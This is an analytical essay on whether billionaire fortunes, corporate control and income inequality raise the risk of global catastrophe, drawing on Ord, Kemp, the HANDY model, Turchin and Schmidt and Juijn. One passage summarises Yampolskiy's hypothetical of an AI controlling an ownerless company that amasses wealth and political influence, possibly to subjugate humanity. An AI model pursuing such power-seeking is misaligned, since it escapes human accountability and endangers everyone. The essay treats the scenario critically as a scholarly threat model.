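# Billionaire wealth, corporate power and the risk of global catastrophe

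## The claim and the terms it needs

Some scholars and campaigners argue that very large private fortunes, and private control of powerful technology, make human extinction or the collapse of global civilisation more likely. The argument joins two fields that long had little contact. Economists who study inequality have measured how much of the world's wealth a few thousand people own, and have worried mainly about the effect of this concentration on democracy. Researchers in the small field of existential risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom helped shape early on with a 2002 article, have catalogued ways humanity might end, but for years paid little attention to ownership.

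Some critics say nobody has shown the link. Others accept that concentrated power is dangerous but think inequality is the wrong target. Some also argue that concentrated control occasionally lowers the risk, since one careful owner can stop something that many competitors would not. Much of the disagreement comes from people using the same words for different things.

### Catastrophes and risk factors

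An existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss could happen even if people survive, for example under a permanent worldwide tyranny. A global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that does severe harm worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a global catastrophe but very probably not an existential one, because the survivors could rebuild. Writers on this subject sometimes use evidence about recoverable catastrophes to support claims about existential ones.

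A risk factor is a condition that makes catastrophe more likely without itself being the catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord used the idea in his book *The Precipice* (2020), with war between great powers as a leading example: such a war need not finish humanity off, but it could drive states to build worse weapons and to stop cooperating. His test compares two probabilities. If X is the catastrophe and F the condition, F is a risk factor when

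P(X | F) > P(X | not F),

that is, when catastrophe is more probable with the condition than without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of existential catastrophe this century were 10% in a world with billionaires and 9% in a world without them. Billionaire wealth would then be a risk factor worth one percentage point, even if no billionaire ever set off a disaster. With the two numbers the other way round, it would be what Ord calls a security factor.

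Humanity has never gone extinct, so there is no record of frequencies, and any estimate of these probabilities has to rest on an argument about causes. The formula can hold even if the fortunes cause none of the danger. Rapid technical change, for example, might produce both large fortunes and dangerous inventions. Worlds with more billionaires would then be more dangerous on average, but confiscating the fortunes would make nobody safer. A policy decision therefore requires comparing the world as it is with the same world after someone has removed the condition and left the rest alone.

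### Inequality, fortunes and control

Wealth inequality is how unevenly people hold assets such as land, houses and shares. Income inequality is how unevenly they receive earnings. Both describe a population, whereas a fortune belongs to one person or family. Corporate control is the legal or practical power to decide what a company does, which can differ from the share of the company someone owns.

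Great personal wealth and control of a large company don't always go together. Steve Ballmer ran Microsoft until 2014 and is reportedly its largest individual shareholder, but other people now run it. Forbes put his wealth at $153 billion on 1 December 2026, according to Nairametrics' *Top 10 richest people in the world as of December 2026* (2026). Greg Abel succeeded Warren Buffett as chief executive of Berkshire Hathaway, a conglomerate with businesses in insurance, energy and manufacturing. Q Radio, reporting on the Forbes list for 2026, gave his wealth as $1 billion, less than a hundredth of Ballmer's. Political power doesn't require wealth either, since a president who can order a nuclear strike need not be rich.

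Inequality can also stay the same while individual fortunes change. Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket, satellite and AI company SpaceX, had $890 billion on the same Forbes count. If his money were given to 890 people already in the richest tenth of humanity, $1 billion each, the largest fortune on earth would be gone, but the richest tenth would still own the same share of the world's wealth. A very unequal population also does not have to be rich. The World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026* describes extreme inequality within sub-Saharan Africa, where the average income is about €10 a day.

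### How much the richest own

The World Inequality Lab estimates that the richest tenth of the world's people own three-quarters of its wealth, while the poorer half own 2%. Income is less concentrated, but the top tenth of earners still receive more than everyone else combined. The richest 0.001%, fewer than 60,000 people, own three times as much as the poorer half. Their share of world wealth has risen from almost 4% in 1995 to over 6% now.

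Billionaires are a smaller group still. UBS (2026), a Swiss bank that manages money for some of them, counted 3,302 in 2026, with a combined $19.7 trillion, up from $15.8 trillion a year earlier. Billionaires in the United States hold about 44% of that sum. Forbes listed 3,428 billionaires with $20.1 trillion, according to City AM's *Forbes 40th Annual World’s Billionaires List*, while Fortune (2026) reported that the data firm Altrata found fewer than 3,800 with $15.1 trillion. The compilers value private assets by different methods and at different dates, so any total is reliable only to within several trillion dollars.

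The $19.7 trillion total also doesn't show what the money is for. UBS identifies 440 billionaires who have committed significant capital to ambitious ventures with very uncertain outcomes, and estimates their combined wealth at $5.6 trillion. Artificial intelligence accounts for nearly 40% of that, or roughly $2.2 trillion. UBS's name for the category, "moonshot", is flattering, but these figures are more useful than the total to anyone worried about dangerous technology.

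Musk became the first person worth a trillion dollars, at least on paper, when SpaceX shares began trading on 12 June 2026. The Reuters journalists Saini and Nishant, in *SpaceX IPO makes Elon Musk world’s first trillionaire*, valued his stake in the company at about $866 billion and expected his whole fortune to exceed $1.1 trillion once trading opened. Bloomberg put his fortune at almost $1.05 trillion at the opening price, in an article that the South China Morning Post ran as *Elon Musk becomes world’s first trillionaire after SpaceX IPO* (2026). Burleigh (2026), in *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again*, put it at $1.32 trillion on 16 June, $957 billion on 24 June, $683.6 billion at the start of August and $1.04 trillion in early October. By December it was below a trillion again, according to Forbes's estimate.

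Between mid-June and August, Musk lost nearly half of the largest fortune ever recorded, but he remained chief executive of SpaceX and Tesla. A fall in the share price is therefore little reassurance to anyone worried about what he can decide.

### Two explicit versions of the claim

In *Human Indignity*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2018) named "extreme wealth" as an additional existential risk. He had in mind trillionaire companies controlled by AI systems, though the phrase seems to be about billionaires when read out of context.

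He reaches them through company law. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern had described how a person could form a limited liability company, sign an operating agreement that binds it to an algorithm's decisions, and then withdraw as its only member. This could leave a company that no human runs, with the right to own property, make contracts and perhaps spend money on political campaigns. Yampolskiy supposed that a capable AI in this position would grow rich by undercutting competitors, by using automated labour that costs it nothing, and by holding investments for a long time. He calculated that a million dollars left for 150 years at the returns of the past century would become $1.6 trillion before inflation, which implies growth of about 10% a year. The company could then use its money to gain political influence. He cited the US Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling as permitting unlimited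 corporate donations to politicians. This overstates the ruling, which freed companies to spend independently on campaigns but left the ban on direct gifts to federal candidates in place. Finally, he saw nothing in current law to stop someone from founding such a company to subjugate or exterminate humanity.

Most of the danger in this story comes from the AI's goal and from the absence of anyone to punish. Yampolskiy quotes another legal scholar, Lynn LoPucki, on that absence: a government can threaten to imprison the human who controls a company, and has nobody to threaten when no human does. A human billionaire can go to prison, will eventually die, and needs a habitable planet in the meantime. On Ord's test, wealth would still be a risk factor if a hostile AI were more likely to succeed rich than poor, and it probably would be. But the wealth would be adding to a danger that somebody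 had already created by other means. (The paper's acknowledgements, as it happens, thank Elon Musk.)

The part that applies to human fortunes is the conversion of money into political power, and there is some evidence for it. The World Inequality Lab reports that the richest tenth of citizens in France and South Korea provide most of the political donations. The economist Gabriel Zucman went much further in a newspaper column a few days after the SpaceX flotation. According to Raw Story's *Economist warns Musk's trillionaire fortune is a 'grave threat' to democracy worldwide* (2026), he argued that a trillion-dollar fortune brings the power to shape public debate, influence policy and buy elections, whatever the virtues of its owner. He described a harm to democracy, and linking that harm to a global catastrophe requires further argument.

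*History is best told as a story of organized crime* (Parr, 2025) quotes Luke Kemp, of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, on the "agents of doom", which he describes as "large, psychopathic corporations and groups which produce global catastrophic risk". He names the military-industrial complex, big tech and the fossil fuel industry. For nuclear weapons, climate change and AI, he blames a very small number of secretive, wealthy groups that compete for profit and power and cover up the risks, rather than humanity at large. This view fits his account of past collapses, in which growing inequality weakens a society before some shock breaks it.

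The charge fits some dangers better than others. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models of their time, are few. Nuclear weapons also have few makers, but states own them, and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads when it had no billionaires. Nuclear weapons are therefore an example of concentrated control, but they are little evidence that private wealth is to blame.

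Climate change is harder to blame on a small group. Jones (2023), in *Beyond ‘Error and Terror’*, reports that the richest tenth of humanity accounted for 52% of cumulative carbon emissions between 1990 and 2015, and the poorest half for 7%. The World Inequality Lab instead assigns the emissions of privately owned firms and other assets to their owners in proportion to their shares, and gets 77% for the richest tenth and 41% for the richest 1%. Responsibility is very unequal by either method, but the richest tenth is about 830 million people, including much of the middle class of the rich countries. Kemp's best answer is that hardly any of those people decide what an oil company does. He points to fossil fuel companies that discovered how much damage their products would cause and then, he says, hid the information. Far fewer people took part in that decision than burned the fuel.

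Jones puts more weight on systems. Early research on catastrophe concentrated on "error and terror", meaning laboratory accidents and cults with a virus. Jones does not reject that work, but argues that political, economic and legal systems shape the incentives of everyone in it, and that for some catastrophes no individual or small group is responsible. Restraining or replacing a few reckless people should help if they are the cause, but if the system rewards recklessness, their successors will behave in much the same way.

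Jones also divides risk into hazard (the thing that does the damage), exposure (who and what is in its path) and vulnerability (how badly they cope). These categories help sort claims about the rich. Someone who fears that a billionaire will launch a dangerous project is worried about a hazard, while the fear that a divided society will handle a pandemic badly is about vulnerability and could be right even if every billionaire were harmless.

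### The proposed mechanisms

Five mechanisms recur in arguments that wealth or control raises the risk of catastrophe:

- Inequality may weaken cooperation by wearing away the trust that people need in order to act together against a shared danger, a concern related to Andreas Schmidt and Daan Juijn's argument about income inequality.
- Rich people and companies may capture the law, so that a dangerous industry in effect writes its own rules; the general term is elite capture, the bending of public institutions to serve a small, powerful group.
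- Owners may profit from a risk that everyone shares, because much of the harm is an externality (a cost that falls on people other than those who decide to incur it) and because limited liability means that a company's owners can lose no more than they invested.
- One person may take a decision for everybody, and the unilateralist's curse makes this worse: when several actors can each take a step alone, the one who misjudges it most favourably is likely to take it.
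- A person or small group may seize power for good, which is a form of lock-in, an arrangement of power or values that nobody can any longer reverse.

These mechanisms have different requirements. Weakened cooperation depends on inequality across a whole population. A single fortune, or a company's lobbying budget, may be enough to capture a regulator. Decisions by one person require that person to have control, but perhaps no personal wealth. A permanent seizure of power could itself be an existential catastrophe, whereas the other mechanisms could cause a catastrophe only through a war, a pathogen, a warming climate or a dangerous AI system.

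### Four questions for any case

Four questions have to have answers before a case can count for or against the claim.

"The rich" is too vague a term for those who hold the power. The term used should identify a person, a board, a company or a government, and make clear whether the power comes from owning shares, holding an office or running a technology that others depend on.

The claim depends on which catastrophe is meant. An oil spill, a lost election and a ruined economy are all serious, but none is a global catastrophe as defined above. If the danger is global, the next question is whether humanity could recover.

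The claim needs to state the steps by which the power leads to catastrophe. An argument with many steps deserves suspicion even when each step sounds plausible. If there are four steps, and each has a 50% chance of happening once the previous one has happened, the chance that all four happen is about 6%. A 6% chance is still alarming if the last step is extinction, but it is far too low to predict that extinction will happen.

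The claim also needs a stated alternative, because Ord's test requires a definite "not F". If one billionaire did not control a technology, it might pass to a government, a rival or thousands of shareholders who want a return, or perhaps nobody would build it. Each alternative gives a different answer. If the next holder would have done the same, the billionaire's wealth explains little of the risk. If the next holder would have been more reckless, concentrated control made the world safer in that instance.

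## Past societal collapses and inequality

Luke Kemp bases his charge against the "agents of doom" on the account of past collapses in his book *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He thinks inequality weakened earlier societies and is now doing the same worldwide.

### How a few people come to rule the rest

Kemp avoids the word "civilisation", which he regards as rulers' propaganda. He calls a society a Goliath when it consists of several dominance hierarchies, such as rulers over subjects, masters over slaves and men over women, with violence behind each. In an interview with the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), he named three conditions that favoured the first Goliaths:

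- Lootable resources are goods that a ruler can see, steal and store. Wheat ripens in plain view at a known time and keeps for years, which suits a tax collector. Yams and taro soon spoil, and farmers can leave sweet potatoes in the ground for months.
- Monopolisable weapons are weapons that a small group can keep to itself, such as bronze swords and axes in the ancient Near East.
- Caged land is land that people cannot easily leave. Desert surrounds the Nile valley, so an Egyptian farmer who disliked the pharaoh had few places to go.

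Kemp's favourite contrast is Papua New Guinea, whose people took up farming at least as early as the Egyptians but grew bananas, yams and taro and never formed a state. In *The Origin of the State* (2022), the economists Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali similarly found that, across many societies, hierarchy followed cereal farming rather than the productivity of the land. The link between cereals and hierarchy is probably the best-supported step in Kemp's argument. His condition about weapons is less well supported, since the first Mexican states arose among people who fought with stone and obsidian.

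Kemp told Mongabay in *To save humanity and nature we must tackle wealth inequality* (2025) that humans spent roughly their first 300,000 years in small nomadic groups without lasting inequality. Farming alone did not produce kings. After people began to farm intensively, about 3,000 years usually passed before a state appeared, and the large cities of the Indus Valley show no clear sign of a ruler. He infers that people actively kept would-be rulers from taking power through ridicule, exile and occasionally murder.

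### How extraction weakens a society

Kemp argues that wealth converts easily into other kinds of power. Rich people can hire soldiers, gain office or buy newspapers, and use that power to take more wealth. He told the Guardian in August 2025 that this leads elites to fight among themselves, spreads corruption, makes ordinary people poorer and sicker, and leaves a small oligarchy making bad decisions about land and territory. In his account, disease, war or a change in climate then breaks the weakened society.

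*Cursed by inequality* (Fairness Foundation, 2025), an account of a talk by Kemp, includes the example of Cahokia, a city in what is now Illinois. The city grew and became more unequal, its rulers built monuments, and its people eventually revolted and left. According to this account, collapse often helped ordinary people because they escaped their rulers and went back to farming for themselves.

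Kemp expects a modern collapse to be more harmful than past ones. Everyone now depends on the same industrial infrastructure and trade, and no territory remains outside the system for people to move to. He dates the change to about 1950, when nuclear weapons and global connections made it possible for a local failure to spread across the planet.

### What Kemp counted

Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025) draws on a database of the lifespans of more than 440 societies over 5,000 years, according to its publisher, Penguin. Kirkus Reviews quotes his average lifespans as 326 years for all states and 155 years for the largest. Using so many cases is a better starting point than selecting a few famous collapses.

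Kemp also worked with the ecologist Marten Scheffer and others on *The vulnerability of aging states*, which applies methods from research on human mortality to 324 pre-modern states. They found that a state's risk of ending rises over its first 200 years and then levels off, so something seems to weaken states slowly. The archaeologist Tim Kohler, who worked on the study, argues in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* that droughts and other outside shocks are often only triggers, whose effect depends on a society's internal condition.

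How long states lasted cannot show that inequality ended them, because exhausted soil, debt or rigid institutions could produce the same pattern. A state also ends when a neighbour conquers it or a general seizes power, which may change little for its farmers.

For inequality itself the sample is much smaller. In the London talk Kemp said that 28 pre-modern states had reached, on average, 77% of the maximum theoretical inequality. The number of cases matches a study by Branko Milanovic, Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson, *Pre-Industrial Inequality* (2011). They measured income inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. A poor society cannot get close to 1, because most of its people would starve. If *m* is average income and *s* is the least a person can live on, the ceiling is roughly

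1 − s/m.

With an average income of twice subsistence, the highest possible Gini is 0.5, and 77% of that is about 0.39, which is not far from the income Gini of the United States today. The elites in these societies took much of the available surplus, but "almost all surplus", the phrase in the talk's summary, is an overstatement.

The 28 societies include England in 1688 and 1801, when it was not close to collapse. If most agrarian states were near the highest level of inequality they could sustain, inequality does little to explain why some fell centuries before others.

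### Rome before and after

Walter Scheidel and Steven Friesen estimated in *The Size of the Economy and the Distribution of Income in the Roman Empire* (2009) that the richest 1.5% of the Roman Empire's population received about a fifth of all income in the second century. The Greek historian Olympiodorus wrote that by the early fifth century, many great households in the city of Rome drew 4,000 pounds of gold a year from their estates.

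Kemp told the Guardian that people became taller and healthier after Rome fell. Height is a reasonable measure of health because childhood hunger and disease stunt growth. Willem Jongman, Jan Jacobs and Geertje Klein Goldewijk analysed bones from some 10,000 people for *Health and wealth in the Roman Empire* (2019). By their measure, health declined during the last two centuries BC and began to improve, slowly at first, from the second century AD.

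The low point fits Kemp's picture of a rich empire with stunted subjects, but the timing of the recovery does not. The recovery began about three centuries before the last western emperor was deposed in 476, so the empire's fall cannot have started it. Health was also worse when population was higher, and an epidemic, the Antonine Plague, reached the empire in about 165. Crowding and infection may explain the Romans' short stature equally well as landlords' greed.

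The end of the western Roman Empire reduced inequality, because senators lost estates and the state that protected them, but it also made many ordinary people poorer. Bryan Ward-Perkins, in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), describes how good pottery and tiled roofs disappeared from humble buildings in much of the west, and how cattle became smaller. Kemp conceded at the London talk that people in Britain experienced the collapse very differently from people elsewhere in Europe.

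The eastern half of the empire is the closest thing to a control. It also had emperors, slaves and great landowners, yet it lasted until 1453. Kemp could answer that eastern landowners were less rich and that the state taxed them more effectively, as some historians believe. But the east also had a capital that was very hard to storm, and rich provinces far from the peoples who crossed the Rhine. Kyle Harper, in *The Fate of Rome* (2017), blames much of the west's fall on climate and epidemics instead. Western senators who avoided tax probably left less money for the army, but nobody can say how much longer the west would have lasted if they had paid.

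### The HANDY model

Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay (2014), in *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)*, turned a related idea into mathematics. They started from the equations for predators and prey, in which wolves multiply while rabbits are plentiful and starve when rabbits run short. In their version humans are the predator and nature is the prey. They added stored wealth, and a class of elites who consume but do not produce. With C for commoners, E for elites, N for nature and W for stored wealth, the four equations are:

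- Commoners: dC/dt = b₁C − m₁C
- Elites: dE/dt = b₂E − m₂E
- Nature: dN/dt = γN(λ − N) − δCN
- Wealth: dW/dt = δCN − fs(C + κE)

The birth rates, b₁ and b₂, are normally 3% a year. The death rates, m₁ and m₂, are 1% when people have enough and rise towards 7% as they starve. γ controls how fast nature regrows, and λ is the level it reaches when nobody uses it. The depletion factor δ is how much each worker extracts from a given amount of nature, and everything extracted enters the store. A commoner's subsistence consumption is s, and an elite consumes κ times as much.

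The remaining term, f, is a rationing factor. It equals 1 while the store, W, is above a threshold, ρ(C + κE), and falls in proportion to W below it. With the usual values this threshold is ten years of full consumption, so commoners begin to go hungry while the store still holds years of supplies.

Motesharrei and his colleagues first found the depletion rate that supports the largest lasting population in a society without elites, and then varied that rate. In the table, "best rate" means the rate that supports the largest lasting population in each type of society, except in the runs with κ = 100, which use the rate for a society without elites.

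| Society | Depletion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No elites | Best rate | Population levels off at its maximum |
| No elites | 2.5 times the best rate | Population overshoots, then settles lower |
| No elites | 4 times | Repeated booms and collapses |
| No elites | 5.5 times | Irreversible collapse of people and nature |
| Elites, κ = 100 | Best rate | Commoners die out, then elites; nature recovers |
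| Elites, κ = 100 | 15 times | Fast, irreversible collapse of people and nature |
| Elites, κ = 10, with adjusted birth rates | Best rate | Population levels off |

Heavy depletion therefore destroys a perfectly equal society. Inequality can also destroy one, and in the fifth run it does so slowly. The run begins with 100 commoners and one-thousandth of an elite person, and for about 500 years it looks the same as the run with no elites. But the elite population grows by 2% a year, which multiplies it a thousandfold in about 350 years. The elites eventually eat so much that the commoners starve, even though nature is still in good condition.

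Under the equations, this outcome is unavoidable when both classes have the same birth rate. The commoner population stops growing when the store falls to two-thirds of the threshold, but the elites are still well fed and their population is growing by 2% a year, so the two populations can never hold steady at the same time. Akhavan and Yorke (2019) proved a general version in *Population collapse in Elite-dominated societies*. If the elite population always grows at least as fast as the commoner population, and keeps growing when the commoner population stops, the ratio of commoners to elites falls towards zero and both classes die out.

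Akhavan and Yorke's proof holds for any κ above 1, where κ is the ratio of elite to commoner consumption. In their model, a society whose elites eat 1% more than commoners eventually dies out, as does one whose elites eat a hundred times more, although the first may take far longer. Many agrarian societies survived even though their elites ate better than peasants, so the model must leave something out. They suggest it is downward mobility, and show that the model can reach a stable balance when enough elites become commoners.

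The one stable type of unequal society in the original paper is also odd. Commoners have a birth rate of 6.5% a year and elites 2%, and there are about 65 elites for every 100 commoners. Since the population is steady, commoners must also die at 6.5% a year, which is close to the model's maximum death rate in a famine.

Motesharrei and his colleagues call HANDY a framework for thought experiments and do not claim that it describes any real society. They do use Easter Island to illustrate collapse from exhausted nature and the Maya to illustrate collapse from lost labour. Badoual, Grammaticos and colleagues (2026), in *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects*, say that recent research has proved the Easter Island story wrong. Severe droughts are a serious rival explanation for the Maya collapse.

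Later work has not filled the gap that matters most for Kemp's claim either. *Modeling the effects of natural disasters, wars, and migrations on sustainability* (2024), by Patry and colleagues, added random shocks to the model, but only for a society without elites. Badoual and colleagues also left out elites, and found that permanent environmental damage always ends in collapse, while late action often prevents extinction if nature can recover. Testing Kemp's claim would require applying the same shocks to equal and unequal versions of the model.

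### Why elites might react late

In the HANDY model, commoners suffer shortages before elites do. If elites normally consume 100 times as much per person as commoners (κ = 100), commoners go short as soon as the society's stored wealth falls below a threshold, whereas elites don't go short until it falls to 1% of that threshold. Motesharrei and colleagues suggest that this buffer helps explain why Roman and Maya elites seemed oblivious to the danger. The long period of prosperity beforehand makes matters worse, because opponents of reform can point to it.

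This explanation is plausible, but the mathematics does not establish it. The elites in the model cannot foresee anything or make decisions. Wealth delays their hunger, but the claim that people who are not hungry will not act is an added assumption.

The economist Amartya Sen observed that no major famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press. Elected politicians would not starve in a famine either, but voters could remove them from office for failing to prevent it. This is better evidence for the idea that insulated rulers respond late, though the rulers in Sen's case are insulated by a lack of accountability and need not be very rich.

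Kemp argues, somewhat differently, that elites often know what is coming but "cannot adapt, because their privilege relies on the structures that cause it". If he is right, better warnings will do little. Even making elites share the harm may fail if they would lose more from reform.

### Turchin and the competition among elites

In the HANDY model, elites do damage through their consumption. Peter Turchin, who studied animal populations before he turned to history, thinks that competition among elites is more dangerous. In his account, which builds on the work of the sociologist Jack Goldstone, wages fall behind the growth of output when there are too many workers for the available land or jobs. Employers and landowners keep the difference, a transfer Turchin calls a "wealth pump". More people then become rich, or train for a place among the rich and powerful. The number of important offices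 hardly grows, so more of them fail to get one, and some of those who fail lead the discontented poor against those who succeeded.

In *Ages of Discord* (2016) he combined these pressures in an index:

political stress = mass mobilisation potential × elite mobilisation potential × state fiscal distress.

Mass mobilisation potential rises when wages fall relative to output per head, and when many people are young and live in towns. Elite mobilisation potential rises when more elites compete for each office and their typical income falls. Fiscal distress combines public debt with distrust of the state. Turchin multiplies the three terms, so angry workers produce little stress if the state is solvent and the elite is united.

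He and Sergey Nefedov tested the theory in *Secular Cycles* (2009) on eight long cycles in England, France, Russia and Rome. As they had expected, revolts and civil wars were much more common when population was stagnant or falling than when it was growing. The sample is small, however, and they had to judge for themselves where each phase began.

Turchin's forecast is harder to dismiss because he made it before the events it predicted. In 2010 he wrote in *Nature* that political instability was likely to grow in the United States and western Europe over the following decade. A decade later he and Andrey Korotayev reported that demonstrations and riots had increased. The forecast deserves some credit, but one success does not show whether the unrest came from the causes he proposed or from others, such as the 2008 financial crisis or the spread of social media.

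In *All Crises are Unhappy in their Own Way*, Turchin, Daniel Hoyer and others drew on a database of more than 150 historical crises and found no typical outcome. Some crises ended in long civil wars, while in others, such as Britain's during the decades of Chartist protest, rulers made concessions and the state survived. So even if Turchin's theory explains why crises begin, it doesn't imply that they must end in collapse.

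His theory also only partly supports worries about billionaires. One trillionaire would hardly change the index, because he or she adds only one person to the elite, but ten thousand disappointed law graduates might change it. Billionaires' fortunes would matter mainly as a sign of low wages, or if their owners used them to keep wages low.

### Catastrophes that reduce inequality

In *The Great Leveler* (2017), Scheidel explains the link between inequality and catastrophe differently. He argues that large falls in inequality have nearly always come from mass warfare, revolution, state collapse or plague, and that inequality tends to climb again in quieter times. The clearest case is the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century. Labour became so scarce that English workers' real wages roughly doubled over the next century or so. Poor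 nutrition may have raised the death toll, but inequality did not cause the disease.

Kemp cites Scheidel in support, and Scheidel has praised *Goliath's Curse* in a comment that Penguin prints. But Scheidel's finding makes the history harder to interpret. If inequality rose slowly in every stable society, and disasters reduced it but struck unequal societies no more often than equal ones, inequality would still be high before each disaster and low afterwards. A historian who studied only the disasters would find the pattern Kemp describes, even though inequality had caused none of them.

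One way to tell the two explanations apart is to compare societies that faced similar shocks and see whether the more unequal ones fell more often. Kemp says that egalitarian societies often survived environmental shocks better. The study of 324 states also gives his view some support, because purely random disasters would produce a constant risk, and the risk rose for two centuries. But he lacks a large set of cases with inequality measured before the shock. The historical data also have a serious weakness as evidence about concentrated wealth. Kemp acknowledged in London that most of the datasets rely on wages, because few records of capital survive.

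Other writers find the wider pattern convincing. *The people's history of collapse*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by a blogger who has spent years reviewing this literature, reports that Kemp's conclusions match patterns the blogger had already found in databases and case studies. In a University of Exeter statement, Scheffer accepts that modern societies differ in many ways from pre-modern ones but warns that we cannot expect them "to be immune to the mechanisms" that destabilised earlier states.

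Oligarchy probably weakened some of the societies that collapsed, alongside epidemics, drought and invasion, but its share of the blame is unknown. Publishers Weekly's review of *Goliath's Curse* goes further than the evidence supports, summarising the book as showing that "out-of-control oligarchy" has caused the breakdown of societies throughout history.

### From fallen states to extinction

None of the societal collapses in Kemp's database caused human extinction. After the Roman state disappeared from the west, its former subjects went on farming, and millions of Maya are alive today. The HANDY model is a poor guide to these collapses because its worst runs kill the whole population. Akhavan and Yorke themselves call this an extreme type of collapse, and archaeologists use the word for much milder declines.

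Kemp's argument that a modern collapse would be worse therefore depends on what has changed since 1950. He compares such a collapse to the downfall of Denmark rather than Somalia, meaning that people would lose a state that keeps them alive and well, whereas Somalis lost a dictatorship. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to cause more suffering, but a weaker reason to expect extinction, which would require a nuclear winter, an engineered pathogen or some other danger that could reach everyone. Global connections can help as well as harm, since trade can bring grain to a country whose harvest has failed, at least until trade breaks down.

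Past collapses are mainly relevant to how vulnerable societies are to shocks. If unequal societies cope worse, inequality could turn a bad pandemic or a run of failed harvests into a global catastrophe. It would add to existential risk if it also made recovery impossible, or if governments under strain became more willing to use their nuclear weapons, but no ancient case can test either possibility.

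The argument about insulated elites also depends on the size of the danger. A Roman senator could survive a famine on stored grain, and a rich family today can move away from a flooded coast and pay more for food, but wealth can't protect them from an event that kills everyone. Insulation can explain carelessness about extinction only if the rich wrongly believe they would survive, or expect to die before it happens.

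## Income inequality in today's democracies

Some researchers have looked for the effects of inequality in present-day countries instead. The most careful argument is Schmidt and Juijn's *Economic inequality and the long-term future* (2023). They think a rich country would reduce existential risk by making its incomes more equal, though they call the argument speculative and don't estimate the size of the effect.

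The argument is about inequality in disposable income, which is what a household has left after taxes and benefits. It mostly leaves wealth aside because most of the research is about income. It concerns differences between people within a country, and only in rich countries, roughly the members of the OECD. The question is whether such a country would do better with somewhat less inequality than it has today. The argument does not cover how much inequality would be ideal, which policy to choose, or whether redistribution is the best way to protect the future. It therefore has little direct bearing on billionaires. Elon Musk's fortune consists almost entirely of shares, and a rise in their price does not normally count as disposable income until he sells.

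### The argument step by step

The argument has four steps:

1. Higher income inequality in a rich country raises its carbon emissions, weakens its institutions, lowers trust, increases polarisation and makes social norms more competitive.
2. Each of these changes makes an existential catastrophe somewhat more likely.
3. Effects in the other direction are too small or too uncertain to cancel them.
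4. A rich country that reduces income inequality, other things equal, therefore reduces existential risk.

Recent studies that control for national income find that, among rich countries, the more unequal ones emit more carbon. Some earlier studies found the opposite, and in poor countries greater equality still goes with higher emissions, perhaps because people who escape poverty buy their first car. Schmidt and Juijn suggest that inequality raises emissions in rich countries by making people work longer hours and compete over status goods. But the direct effect on existential risk is probably tiny. Toby Ord put the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 1,000. If inequality were responsible for 5% of that risk, it would add 0.005 percentage points. The indirect effect could be larger, for example if drought led to wars over water.

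Schmidt and Juijn compare good institutions to a strong immune system, which helps against any infection. A state that can run a health service and negotiate treaties is better prepared for most dangers, including ones nobody has foreseen. Inequality weakens such a state through elite capture, and they expect the industries that capture it to care mainly about the next few years. An elite could conceivably be far-sighted, but they doubt that rich people's patience as investors would turn into concern for people born in a thousand years. If a society relied on such an elite and this went wrong, the public might be unable to take back control.

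The link through norms is the most speculative. More equal countries give more development aid and do better on the Global Peace Index, which ranks countries by violence and militarisation. Schmidt and Juijn suppose that people who are used to solidarity at home will extend it to foreigners and future generations, and will handle new technology more wisely. They admit in a note that this departs from their original question, because it attributes some of the effect to the norms that keep inequality low rather than to low inequality itself. A recession that hit high earners hardest would also reduce inequality, but there is no reason to think it would make people more generous.

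Schmidt and Juijn's argument became broader between their 2021 working paper and the published article. The working paper separated short-term from long-term effects by discounting future wellbeing at 5%, 0.2% or 0% a year, while the article uses periods of 50 years, 500 to 1,000 years, and the whole future. The article also adds the danger that bad values become locked in, and a discussion of limitations that calls for research on wealth and on global inequality. The working paper concluded that it was rational to give existential catastrophe a lower probability "conditional on lower levels of inequality", which is almost exactly Ord's test for a risk factor. The article replaces this with the claim that equality could improve the expected value of the long-term future, mainly by reducing existential risk. The two versions cite nearly the same evidence, so the empirical case did not get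 much stronger.

### Trust and deaths in disasters

Stephen Knack and Philip Keefer, in *Does Social Capital Have an Economic Payoff?* (1997), compared surveys from 29 market economies and found more trust where incomes were higher and more equal, and where people were better educated and ethnically more alike. The Nordic countries have long combined high trust with high incomes, good schools and low inequality, so it is hard to separate these explanations by comparing countries. Alberto Alesina and Eliana La Ferrara partly avoided this problem in *Who Trusts Others?* (2002) by comparing places within the United States. They found less trust in communities with wide income gaps, though this may partly reflect where trusting people choose to live.

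The link between trust and catastrophe is better supported. *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yang and Sandberg, 2022) argues that the outcome of most such risks depends on how well governments, scientists and other groups use information scattered among many people. As a partial test, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) compared 177 countries and territories and found lower infection rates where people trusted their government and one another. This is also a correlation, but it concerns a global disaster.

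Whether inequality appears to raise or lower the risk of an economic crisis can depend on its effect on trust. *Crisis Propagation in a Heterogeneous Self-Reflexive DSGE Model* (2021) describes a simulated economy in which households spend less when they lose confidence. More inequality made an economy-wide crisis less likely, because panics tended to stay within one part of the population. The modellers warn that this result may be misleading because they left out the effect of inequality on trust. If people in unequal societies panic more easily, the result could reverse.

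Schmidt and Juijn cite the economist Matthew Kahn for direct evidence that unequal countries cope worse with shocks. Kahn's *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005) studied annual disaster deaths in 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Rich countries had as many disasters as poor ones but fewer deaths, and democracies and countries with better institutions also lost fewer people. According to Schmidt and Juijn, more equal countries had significantly lower death rates even after Kahn allowed for GDP. But Kahn used income inequality as one of several stand-ins for the quality of institutions, so his result may show only that good institutions save lives.

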